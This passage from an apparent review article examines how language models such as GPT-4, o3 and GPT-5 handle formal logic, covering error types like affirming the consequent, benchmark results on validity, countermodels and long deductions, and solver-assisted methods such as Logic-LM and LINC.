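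*GPT-4 Can't Reason* contains the most detailed examples. In it, Konstantine Arkoudas gave 21 problems to GPT-4 and questioned it about its explanations. He wrote most of the problems himself and altered the rest so that GPT-4 could not simply recall the answers. By his account, GPT-4 solved none of them.

### Invalid rules

In one game in *Lost in the Logic*, Grant must be on stage whenever a woman is. GPT-3.5 wrongly deduced that a woman must be on stage whenever Grant is. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which turns "if A then B" into "if B then A". In another game, Wong can be on the team only if Myers and Yoder are. GPT-4 worked out that Wong was not on the team and concluded that Myers could not be on it either. This is a related fallacy, denying the antecedent, which turns "if A then B" into "if not A then not B".

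The valid way to reverse "if A then B" is "if not B then not A", called the contrapositive, and both models sometimes failed to use it. Malik describes ten types of error and gives separate counts for both models on six of them:

| Error in the 20 questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating "if A then B" as "if B then A" | 4 | 3 |
| Treating "if A then B" as "if not A then not B" | 2 | 2 |
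| Not using "if not B then not A" | 3 | 2 |
| Concluding B without establishing A | 1 | 1 |
| Drawing a conclusion that the cited rule does not support | 5 | 2 |
| Contradicting something it had just written | 6 | 3 |

GPT-4 made almost as many errors with "if" as GPT-3.5 (8 against 10), but fewer of the last two kinds (5 against 11). These counts are too small to prove a difference, and they depend on one person's reading. Some of the categories also overlap. Malik says the models rarely broke a rule in its forward direction. One rule was that if Felipe is off stage, Jaclyn is too, and GPT-3.5 accepted an arrangement with Felipe off stage and Jaclyn on stage. Malik calls this a contrapositive error, but the arrangement breaks the rule whether it is read forward or as its contrapositive.

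GPT-4 drew an unsupported conclusion in one logic game, in which three of seven workers join a project. Quinn and Ruiz can each join only as leader, and there is one leader. Smith can join only if Taylor does. If Wells joins, neither Ruiz nor Verma can. GPT-4 was asked who must join if Taylor does not. Without Taylor, Smith is out too. At most one of Quinn and Ruiz can join, and at most one of Wells and Verma. Those four can therefore fill at most two of the three places, so the remaining worker, Xue, must join. GPT-4 answered Wells and cited the rule about Wells, but that rule only determines who must stay out if Wells joins.

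Arkoudas found that GPT-4 got an equally basic rule wrong. He asked it for a situation in which P implies Q, and some object a has P but not Q. No such situation exists. GPT-4 suggested "even" for P, "positive" for Q and −2 for a. It wrote that not every even number is positive, but also that all the conditions were met. The request was leading because it implied that such a situation exists. But when Arkoudas asked GPT-4 to prove either that such a situation exists or that it doesn't, GPT-4 again answered that one exists.

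### Negation, "all" and "some"

GPT-3.5 had trouble with rules of the form "one or the other, but not both". In *Lost in the Logic*, one rule was that either Kayne or Novetzke, but not both, becomes an ambassador. GPT-3.5 approved a list that made both of them ambassadors, Novetzke to Venezuela and Kayne to Zambia. GPT-4 handled such rules well in the 20 questions.

GPT-4 did worse when "not" was combined with "all" and "some", because the meaning then depends on scope, or how much of the sentence each word governs. Arkoudas asked it, in symbols, to prove or disprove that no barber shaves exactly those people who do not shave themselves. The statement is provable, because such a barber would shave himself if and only if he did not. GPT-4 replied that the answer depended on further information. According to Arkoudas, it had moved the "not". The statement has the form ¬∃x∀y(…), "there is no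 such barber", but GPT-4 seemed to analyse ∃x¬∀y(…), "someone is not such a barber".

Another of his problems compares "each thing has P exactly when it has Q" with "everything has P exactly when everything has Q." Suppose the things are whole numbers, P is "even" and Q is "odd." The second statement is true because "everything is even" and "everything is odd" are both false, but the first fails for every number.

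GPT-4 wrongly claimed to prove that the two statements are equivalent. It took an arbitrary x, assumed that x had property P, and concluded that everything had P. This step is invalid because a proof can generalise from an arbitrary object only if it assumes nothing special about that object. GPT-4 withdrew the step when Arkoudas questioned it, but made the same mistake in later attempts.

These examples fit Wan and colleagues' broader finding that most of the models they tested did better on rules without "all" and "some" than on rules with them.

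### Added assumptions and overlooked premises

Some faulty proofs look convincing because they add an unstated assumption. In one of Arkoudas's problems, GPT-4 had to decide whether something that comes first in a pair on each of two lists must also come first in a pair that is on both lists. It need not, because one list could contain only (1, 2) and the other only (1, 3). Then 1 comes first on both lists, but they share no pair. GPT-4 claimed to prove that it must. It considered the case in which the two second members are the same, then continued as if they always were. When Arkoudas pointed this out, GPT-4 withdrew the claim.

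Models also left out premises they had been given. In a seating puzzle in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, five people sit in a row, with persons 1 and 3 on either side of person 5, and persons 2 and 4 next to each other. Person 5 can't have the middle seat, because that would leave persons 2 and 4 at opposite ends. GPT-4 answered that person 5 must sit in the middle. It mentioned the rule about persons 2 and 4, but met it by putting person 4 in a seat that was already taken. When asked for a proof, it checked only the rule about persons 1 and 3.

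Both models also struggled to combine rules about numbers with "if" rules. This happened in all three of Malik's questions that depended on the size of a group, such as a team of at least four.

Parmar and colleagues report that models sometimes relied more on what they had learned in training than on the information in the question. One of Arkoudas's problems may be an example. He asked GPT-4 whether Boston would be to the left or right of someone in South Dakota facing south towards Texas. GPT-4 answered "right" and gave Boston's location in the northeastern United States as the reason. East is to the left of someone facing south, but it is on the right of an ordinary map, so GPT-4 may have relied on the usual map layout instead of the direction given in the question.

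The opposite mistake is to ignore background knowledge needed to answer the question. Arkoudas told GPT-4 that Mable had a pulse at 9 a.m., had normal blood pressure at 7 p.m. and died at 11 p.m., and asked whether she was alive at noon. GPT-4 said it was impossible to be certain. The answer "yes" strictly requires the further premise that the dead do not come back to life, which Arkoudas reasonably expected GPT-4 to supply. But if a test penalises outside knowledge in one question and requires it in another, it has to be clear when such knowledge should be used.

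### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A model can make only valid steps and still not reach the answer. Saparov and He tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, OpenAI models that came before ChatGPT, on PrOntoQA. The models were generally good at individual steps but had difficulty planning a proof when several valid steps were available. In the problem described earlier, "Fae is a mammal" is a valid step that does not help. The researchers called the models "greedy" because the models tended to take an available step without systematically exploring the alternatives.

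Parmar and colleagues found that models sometimes overlooked the correct chain of reasoning. Malik found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes stopped partway through a chain of "if" rules.

Other problems require the solver to consider separate cases. In one of Arkoudas's problems, five blocks stand in a stack. The second from the top is green and the fourth is not, and the solver is asked whether a green block must sit directly on one that isn't green. The answer is yes. If the third block is green, it sits on the fourth, which isn't green. If the third block isn't green, the green second block sits on it.

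GPT-4 tried two colourings instead. It wrongly said that one of them had no green block on a non-green one, and concluded that the question could not be settled. That conclusion was also a mistake, because a genuine countermodel would have settled the question.

### Could the models correct themselves?

*Lost in the Logic* also tested whether models could correct their errors. When a model gave a wrong answer, Malik told it so without revealing the right one, asked it to diagnose its mistake, and had it try again using the diagnosis. On 43 questions about two-group games, GPT-4's correct answers rose from 19 to 30, and GPT-3.5's from 9 to 20.

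The improvement is smaller than it looks. On the second attempt, GPT-4 correctly answered 11 of the 24 questions it had missed, and GPT-3.5 answered 11 of 34. Guessing among the four remaining answers would get about 6 right for GPT-4 and 8 or 9 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did clearly better than that, but GPT-3.5 did not do much better. Malik also asked for a second attempt only after a mistake, so the models could not change right answers to wrong ones. A fairer comparison would include a second attempt with no diagnosis.

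A solution could reach the right answer on the second attempt and still contain a mistake. In the project question, GPT-4's revised solution correctly chose Xue but said that Wells could not join without Verma, when the rule is that Wells and Verma can't both join.

### Did these errors show that GPT-4 could not reason?

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas argues that reasoning means deriving the right answer for the right reasons, so a test has to examine explanations as well as answers. He accepts that people make mistakes too, but distinguishes slips, which a competent person corrects when paying attention, from errors that reveal a missing concept. If a person kept making GPT-4's errors under questioning, Arkoudas would conclude that they did not understand what it means for one thing to follow from another. Many correct answers elsewhere would not change his mind, because he would suspect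 memorisation or cheating.

The Language Log post *LLMs can't reason?* largely agreed with Arkoudas, but one commenter, Mehmet Oguz Derin, objected that the models' design limited how deeply they could reason, not whether they could reason at all. Arkoudas's transcripts partly support this objection. GPT-4 proved one half of the even-and-odd claim, and it correctly ruled out one of the suspects in a murder puzzle. Arkoudas could attribute these successes to memory, but GPT-4's errors alone do not show that memory explains them.

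Other critics asked whether the errors were repeatable. On the discussion site Hacker News, the commenter owenversteeg reported that GPT-4 in ChatGPT solved five of the problems, including those about Boston, Mable and the blocks, but failed a sixth, a card puzzle that most people also get wrong. Others in the thread reproduced the failures on Boston and Mable. One of them got a better answer about Mable after adding an instruction that described the model as good at reasoning.

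Another commenter, benlivengood, repeated a problem in which GPT-4 had to count 27 negation signs. GPT-4 got the right number in three of ten runs, and benlivengood argued that every such study should repeat each prompt at least ten times. These reports are informal, and the commenters may not have tested the same system as Arkoudas because OpenAI kept changing the model in ChatGPT. Arkoudas had warned that GPT-4's output could vary, though in his experience the errors tended to recur.

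An even bigger difficulty is that Arkoudas chose the 21 problems by hand, and at least two came from an earlier article about ChatGPT's failures, so GPT-4's score of zero does not give a general success rate. If the problems had been a random sample of some larger set, that score would make it unlikely that GPT-4 could solve more than about 13% of the set.

Arkoudas's strongest evidence is that GPT-4 repeated errors after he had pointed them out, but it may have been copying its earlier wrong answers, which were still in the long conversations. Malik noticed that showing a model its earlier wrong answer made it much more likely to give the same answer again, and so left the old answer out of the revision prompt. Starting a new conversation after each error would have helped Arkoudas tell whether GPT-4 lacked a concept or was copying its own mistakes.

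The transcripts show that GPT-4 could write a confident, well-organised proof containing a basic error. This supports Arkoudas's advice to check such proofs mechanically, but the transcripts do not show that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable" of reasoning.

### Which of these errors remain?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is clearest for formal proofs. Models still write invalid steps in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's ProofGrid tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on one proof-writing task. To score that high, a model must usually find steps that lead to the conclusion without using invalid rules, mishandling negation or relying on unstated assumptions. So by 2025 at least one model could do this, in a setting with little ordinary language. Most ProofGrid tasks do not use "all" or "some", so the result provides little evidence about errors of scope.

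The evidence on overlooked premises and remembered facts is less direct. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey research on many kinds of mistake and conclude that significant failures persist, even in simple situations. They cite work from 2025 in which earlier information disrupted models' recall of later updates far more than it disrupts people's, which could cause a model to overlook a premise. They also cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models stuck to learned patterns after the context had changed, as GPT-4 may have done with the map. These studies don't measure how often the strongest models of late 2026 make these errors in logic problems.

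## Which logical skills improved with reasoning models?

Reasoning models can build countermodels, which earlier models mostly could not, and they translate sentences into logic more accurately. Their gains in judging whether a conclusion follows look smaller, partly because earlier models already scored well on the available tests. They still get about a fifth of exam questions wrong, though faulty answer keys may explain some of these errors.

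### Did progress stall before reasoning models?

*Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) compared three leading models from December 2023 with three from August 2024. The tests used PrOntoQA, which generates new problems on demand, making contamination less likely. The problems took one to three steps to solve, contradicted the real world and included irrelevant statements. Each model answered about 300 problems with each of six prompts. One prompt gave no advice on how to reason, while others included a worked example or explained a strategy from automated theorem proving, such as working "bottom up" from the facts to the answer.

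When the prompt gave no advice on how to answer, GPT-4 usually answered only "True" or "False" and was right 83% of the time. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and was right 93% of the time. But when the prompt included a worked example, GPT-4 scored 94% and GPT-4o 93%. McGinness and Baumgartner concluded that almost all the improvement since GPT-4 came from training or hidden instructions that made newer models reason step by step without being asked.

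That explanation fits the figures, but this test could hardly have detected any other kind of progress. GPT-4 already scored 99% when told to work "top down", from the question back to the facts, so newer models had almost no room to improve.

The same researchers added three reasoning models from June 2025 in a follow-up, *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025):

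| Model | No advice | Taught to work bottom up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73.3% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7% | 100% |
| o3 (2025) | 96.7% | 100% |

The reasoning models did best without advice. With the plain prompt, at least 99% of their correct answers included every necessary step, compared with 91% for GPT-4o and 60% for Llama. But GPT-4 could already match their accuracy on problems this short with the right prompt.

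### Three skills tested separately

LogicSkills, the source of the earlier example about raths, is a harder test. Rabern and colleagues wrote a program to generate its 1,500 items and used a solver, Z3, to check them. The items test three skills:

- **Judging validity (600 items).** The model reads three to five premises and chooses which of six conclusions must follow. It gets no credit if it misses one or adds a wrong one.
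- **Translation (600 items).** The model turns a sentence into a formula, using a list of symbols it has been given. Any logically equivalent formula counts as correct.
- **Countermodels (300 items).** The model reads an invalid argument in symbols and must build a countermodel with three objects.

Half of the validity and translation items use English words and half use nonsense words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Rabern and colleagues classify the last two models as reasoning models.

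| Model | Validity, English | Validity, nonsense | Translation, English | Translation, nonsense | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 46 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86 | 84 | 69 | 66 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 15 |
| Phi-4 | 73 | 80 | 57 | 51 | 14 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 76 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 87 | 72 | 74 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 96 | 79 | 76 | 13 |
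| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94 | 96 | 76 | 71 | 42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 95 | 85 | 82 | 89 |
| o3 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 97 | 99 |

GPT-4o scored 86.3% on validity overall but only 10.0% on countermodels. OpenAI's o3 scored 98.8% on validity, 98.7% on countermodels and 95.3% on translation.

One countermodel item shows why the task is difficult. Its seven premises are in symbols, but they are easier to follow if we read the predicates as "monkey", "donkey", "human", "kicked", "chased" and "saw". The letters a, b and c are names, and two names may refer to the same individual.

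1. Everything is exactly one of these: a monkey, a donkey or a human.
2. There is at least one of each.
3. No monkey kicked a monkey.
4. If no human chased c, then b is a monkey.
5. If no donkey saw c, then some donkey did not see b.
6. If every human saw c, then, if b is a monkey, every donkey kicked c.
7. c kicked itself, and every human saw a.

The conclusion is that c is a monkey. To build a countermodel, let object 0 be a monkey, 1 a donkey and 2 a human. Since c kicked itself, it can't be a monkey under premise 3, so let c be the donkey and let that be the only kick. Let a and b both name the monkey, which makes premise 4 true. Let the human see the monkey, with no other seeing and no chasing, which completes premise 7. Premise 5 is true because the donkey did not see b, and premise 6 is true because the human did not see c. All the premises now hold, but the conclusion is false because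 c is a donkey.

Each choice is simple, but it can affect several premises. If b named the donkey instead, premise 4 would be false, because no human chased c. About 73% of the models' wrong countermodels were properly formed but failed to refute the argument, typically because they made at least one premise false.

Rabern and colleagues suggest that conventional models may judge validity correctly without reliably translating the premises or looking for countermodels. That is plausible, but validity questions also provide more help because they list the possible answers, whereas a model has to construct a countermodel from scratch and get every detail right. It could understand what a countermodel is and still lose track of the premises while building one.

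The gap between conventional and reasoning models is too large to be chance, and size does not explain it. Qwen3-32B has less than half as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as Llama 3.1 70B, yet it scored 89% on countermodels, compared with 12% for Llama. But the models also differ in training data and developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training a model to reason. Testing one model with its long chain of thought switched on and off would be more informative.

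### Nonsense words and skills that did not transfer

Replacing English words with nonsense words made little difference to the models' scores. They averaged 83.0% on validity with English words and 84.4% with nonsense words, and 70.7% and 69.2% on translation. Rabern and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were not relying mainly on the meanings of the words.

This is good evidence that the models can follow logical form without familiar vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that they ignore what they know about the world, because even the English sentences describe things nobody has prior beliefs about, such as whether Hazel kicked Lewis or every donkey chased every monkey. The test therefore can't detect a content effect, the tendency to accept arguments because their conclusions are believable.

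Rabern and colleagues also tested whether training a model on translation and countermodels would improve its validity score. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 100,000 translation examples, 100,000 countermodel examples, or both. The translation examples raised its translation score from 8.3% to 95.0%, and the countermodel examples raised its countermodel score from 0% to 23.0%. But its validity score rose only from 36.7% to 39.7% after translation training, and fell to 32.0% after countermodel training.

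Training on both sets lowered accuracy on the validity items to 21.3%, mostly because the model stopped giving usable answers. The share of replies that chose among the six conclusions fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy within those replies hardly changed (37.7% before, 35.0% after). The new skills did not transfer, but the model's judgement of validity did not get much worse. It had learned the answer format of its training examples, which included no validity items. This result comes from one small model and doesn't show that the three skills are separate in a model such as o3.

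### Reasoning models on exam questions

*Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested seven reasoning models on more natural material. Its benchmark, LogiEval, has 6,235 questions in English and Chinese from the LSAT, the GMAT, civil service and bank recruitment exams, and other aptitude tests. All seven models, including DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, scored between 78.7% and 81.4%.

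These scores are too close to rank the models, especially as the paper's figures don't quite agree. R1's reported total is 81.4%, but averaging its scores on the ten task formats, weighted by number of questions, gives 82.4%, and the same calculation for the four types of reasoning gives 79.4%. The spread among these three totals is larger than the gap between the best and worst models.

Differences between tasks are clearer. The models scored 81% to 90% on analysing short arguments but only 52% to 73% on syllogisms, which are arguments built from statements such as "all A are B" and "some B are C". The lowest syllogism scores, from Grok 3 and o4-mini, are poor but well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, although Liu and colleagues describe them as near-random.

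It is surprising that reasoning models would struggle with syllogisms when o3 and Qwen3-32B did so well on LogicSkills, which also uses "all" and "some". One possible reason is that the tests may use different rules. Traditional logic assumes that raths exist, so it lets us infer "some raths are uffish" from "all raths are uffish". First-order logic does not allow this inference, because it counts "all raths are uffish" as true even if there are no raths. If an exam uses the traditional rule, a model that applies first-order logic will lose marks. The LogicSkills item above avoids this problem by stating that at least one of each kind exists. Checking which syllogisms the models missed would show how much this difference matters.

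### Why a "hard" subset gives low scores

Liu and colleagues also made a harder test, LogiEval-Hard, from the 1,617 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B got wrong in at least two of three attempts. (One passage in the paper names QwQ-32B instead.) Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 38.0% on this test, compared with 80.8% on the full benchmark. The researchers write that every model they evaluated scored below 40%, but they give figures only for Gemini. They conclude that models of different sizes share fundamental weaknesses.

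Selecting questions this way lowers scores, because the model used for the selection would do very badly on them, as would any model that tends to make the same mistakes. If Gemini's mistakes had been unrelated to Qwen's, it would still have scored about 81% on the hard subset, so the two models clearly share many mistakes. The full score already includes these errors, so the 38% is not evidence of additional weakness. Gemini missed about 1,200 questions in all, about 1,000 of them in the hard subset. It correctly answered about 96% of the roughly 4,600 questions outside that subset.

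The method also tends to select questions with wrong answer keys. If 5% of LogiEval's keys were wrong, or about 310, a model that reasoned perfectly would miss nearly all of those questions. Almost all of them would then end up in the hard subset and make up about 19% of it.

Something similar happened with FOLIO. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) removed 22 faulty questions from a set of 204 and had GPT-4 answer the rest by two very different methods. Both methods failed on 21 questions, and 16 of those turned out to be ambiguous or incorrect. Finding out whether LogiEval-Hard has a similar problem would require checking its answer key. One reason to check is that Gemini scored only 28% on the subset's 982 entailment questions, below the 33% or so expected from guessing among three answers. This suggests that the model's answers differ systematically from the key, and either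 could be wrong.

### Translating a problem for a solver

Researchers can have a language model translate a problem for a solver to work out, instead of making the model itself better at logic. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) does this in three stages. Suppose a puzzle has five books on a shelf, with the blue book to the right of the yellow one. The language model gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and writes "blue_book > yellow_book". A solver then finds positions that satisfy all the constraints, and a final stage turns the result into an answer. The solver's reasoning will be correct if the translation is correct. If the solver cannot run the translation, the system uses an ordinary chain of thought instead.

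The table shows Pan and colleagues' results for GPT-4, along with the percentage of its translations that the solver could run.

| Test | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100 |
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 |
| FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100 |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

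The solver helped on four tests but hurt on PrOntoQA, even though every PrOntoQA translation ran. A translation can run and still misstate the problem. On AR-LSAT's logic games, only 32.6% of the translations ran at first. Sending the solver's error messages back to GPT-4 raised that share to 39.8%.

LINC works similarly, but it translates each problem ten times and takes the most common answer. With GPT-4, it scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, 26 points above chain of thought. On FOLIO, whose sentences are more natural, it scored 72.5% and chain of thought scored 75.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

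Olausson and colleagues found three main kinds of translation failure. Some formulas broke the rules of the formal language. Others left out facts that a reader would take for granted. In one FOLIO problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read the book *Walden*. The formulas did not state that Harry is a person, so the prover could not conclude that he gained knowledge. The third kind came from the choice of symbols. GPT-4 translated "Nazi German politician" as a single property, so the prover could not infer that the man was German.

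Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that choosing symbols is a separate task from translating with them. "Every student passed some exam" can be written with a single property, "passed some exam", but then no formula can express which exam a student passed. Whether that matters depends on the other sentences to be translated. LogicSkills supplies the symbols, so o3's 95.3% on translation doesn't show how well it would choose them. Accuracy on a reasoning test is also an imperfect measure, because a wrong formula can still lead to the right answer.

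When information is lost, the solver often answers "uncertain". On FOLIO, LINC answered "uncertain" 57% of the time, compared with 41% for chain of thought. But when LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. That could make LINC the better choice where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

Whether a solver helps also depends on the type of problem. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) found that GPT-4o scored 71.7% on ZebraLogic when it wrote a Python program for a solver, compared with 28.2% using chain of thought. On EntailmentBank, where many of the necessary rules are unstated, translating problems into the programming language Prolog lowered its score from 81.8% to 27.4%. The paper concludes that solvers help when a problem needs a long search but little unstated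 knowledge. The EntailmentBank result probably overstates the harm, because GPT-4o was given no worked example of a translation. Without one, Prolog barely improved its ZebraLogic score (28.9%).

### Do solvers still help in 2026?

They help some recent models, according to Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*. They tested GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, most of which are lighter versions built for speed or low cost. These are the average scores:

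| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0 | 83.2 | 65.4 | 95.2 |
| Short chain of thought | 80.9 | 87.0 | 65.0 | 99.5 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 81.6 | 73.9 | 97.8 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 96.4 | 64.8 | 100 |
| Hybrid | 88.4 | 96.8 | 78.8 | 100 |

Unlike the two 2023 methods, Canoğlu and Qara's own hybrid method beats chain of thought on every test, though PrOntoQA leaves almost no room for improvement. The model first writes a proof and a verdict, and a prover then checks each step separately, so a bad translation ruins only one step instead of the whole problem. If the model's verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the statement or its negation from the premises and the steps that passed. Across the four tests, this corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong.

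Much of the benefit of solvers comes from correcting models that answer "uncertain" too often. On ProverQA, whose problems take six to nine steps, the models gave that answer 47% of the time, although it was correct for only about a third of the problems. A stronger model that finishes more of its proofs would have less to gain from a solver. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already score almost 100% on PrOntoQA without one, so ProverQA would be a better test of whether solvers still improve the accuracy of the strongest models.

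Solvers can also save computing power. McGinness and Baumgartner had three small models, with 10 to 14 billion parameters, translate PrOntoQA problems for the Z3 solver. They ran Z3 on each question and its negation, and asked for a new translation if the results were inconsistent. With one worked example in the prompt, the small models scored 98.3% to 99.7%, using about a fifth to a quarter of the computation DeepSeek R1 needed to score 94.3%.

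## What happens as problems get longer?

A model can know every rule it needs and still fail on a long problem, because one mistake can make the answer wrong. Most of the tests described so far need fewer than ten steps, so they reveal little about this kind of failure. Other researchers have built problems that they can enlarge without changing the rules. Accuracy falls as these problems grow, even for reasoning models, though the newer models handle much larger problems before it does.

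### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the answer, then it completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it would finish 70 steps about half the time. At 99.9%, it would finish about 690 steps half the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises that a gain that looks tiny on a short test can make much longer tasks possible.

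A model that checks its work and backtracks can repair a mistake, so it may do better than pⁿ. Models can also do worse. The same paper found that accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, and that models made more mistakes when their earlier ones were still in the text. Using a larger model did not fix this, though a long chain of thought helped.

A problem can also be long because it has many constraints to satisfy at once or a lot of text to read, even if it doesn't require deep reasoning. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varied three features separately: reasoning depth, the number of "and"s and "or"s in the rules, and the number of distracting rules that do not affect the answer. Across eight models, accuracy fell as each feature increased. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 coped better than the others with distracting rules.

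### Larger logic grids

ZebraLogic's puzzles about houses and their occupants get longer mainly through added constraints. Lin and colleagues generated 40 puzzles for each grid size from 2 × 2 to 6 × 6 and grouped them by how many ways the grid could be filled in without using the clues. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved completely.

| Model | Under 10³ ways | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ | All |
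|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 | 78.7 |
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 81.0 |

The two reasoning models, R1 and o1, still solved most puzzles at sizes where the other two solved almost none. The comparison slightly favours o1, because Lin and colleagues ran that model three times and took its best result.

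The number of possible grids is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a few good clues can rule out nearly all of them. Lin and colleagues also counted how often the solver Z3 hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. Most models struggled once this count passed 20. An early version of o1 wrote about 400 tokens of hidden reasoning per contradiction on easier puzzles, but above about 30 contradictions its reasoning stopped growing in proportion. Lin and colleagues suggest it had reached its maximum reasoning capacity.

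Repeated attempts helped GPT-4o more than asking it to check its work. With 128 attempts per puzzle, it found the right grid at least once for 69.1% of puzzles, though for only 7% of the largest. Taking the most common answers from 32 attempts gave 38.0%. Asking GPT-4o to look for mistakes raised its score from 31.7% to 33.0%, and asking again lowered it to 32.1%. Reaching 69.1% in practice would require picking out the right attempt, which a program can do for these puzzles by checking each finished grid against the clues.

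### Longer deductions

Models also fail on problems that don't require a long search. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) removed the search from their benchmark, ProloNg. The model is given facts and rules in Prolog and must determine whether a given statement is provable. Only one rule could establish each conclusion, so there are no dead ends to explore.

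One of their small examples is about office security. Alice may use the HR portal if she has approval and training. Approval requires that the portal is authorised and Alice is verified, verification requires a background check, and the background check requires a confirmed identity. The given facts are that Alice has training and a confirmed identity and that the portal is authorised, so she may use it. The proof has a depth of four. The program makes an unprovable version of a problem by changing one fact.

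At depth 22, a typical problem has about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts and takes up 62,000 tokens. A proof uses all the rules and roughly half the facts, so it takes more work than a depth of 22 suggests. To succeed half the time, a model with independent errors could make only about one mistake per 8,000 rules and facts it uses.

All eight reasoning models started near 100% accuracy, and most were close to the 50% chance level beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to depth 12, dropped sharply between 14 and 16, and ended near chance. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and still scored 67% at depth 20. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, an earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, reported that all the models eventually fail to beat chance. That is too strong for GPT-5.5 at depth 20, since 67% is clearly better than chance with 200 problems at each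 depth.

At depth 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected almost every statement rather than guessing at random. It wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, which gave it a score of about 47% on a balanced test. Two smaller Qwen models failed because they ran out of tokens before answering. A larger token limit might help those two, but most of the other models stopped well short of their limits.

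In these problems the text gets longer as the proof gets deeper, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the two. They tested four models with downloadable weights on texts of about 2,600 tokens, asking questions of different depths about each text. The same models had looked up a single fact in a 133-token text with 99.1% accuracy. In the longer texts, their average accuracy was 85.5% for looking up a single fact and 68.3% at depth 10. Longer text therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and deeper reasoning lowered it by about another 17.

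### Judging one case or listing them all

A problem with very few statements can also require many judgements. For example, "it is raining and cold" and "it is raining" can both be true, both be false, or only the second can be true, but the first can't be true without the second. *LogiConBench*, a paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, has two tasks of this kind with two to five statements. In the first, the model judges whether one assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements is contradictory. In the second, it must list every assignment that isn't contradictory.

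The paper reports that the strongest models score 85% to 95% on judging, but the best average on listing, from GPT-5, is only 34%. Both figures depend on the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 60% on judging without solved examples and 87% with three. GPT-5 averaged 29% on listing without examples and 34% with three solved examples and their reasoning. The paper's statement that most other models stayed below 1% on listing is true for prompts without examples (eight of the other 13 models) but not for the prompts that gave GPT-5 its 34% (five of 13).

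Accuracy should be much lower for listing all the consistent assignments than for judging a single one. Five statements have 32 possible assignments, so a model that made the list by judging each in turn would have to be right 32 times. The next table uses GPT-5's judging accuracy to calculate how often it would produce a perfect list if its errors were independent.

| Statements | Assignments | Judging accuracy | Expected perfect lists | Actual perfect lists |
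|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 93.2% | 75% | 41.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 92.4% | 53% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 93.0% | 31% | 29.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 89.7% | 3% | 15.5% |

With three or four statements, accumulated errors explain the low scores almost exactly. With five, GPT-5 did better than the formula predicts, perhaps because understanding how two statements are related settles several assignments at once. Oddly, with two statements, GPT-5 got most lists wrong even though it had only four assignments to consider.

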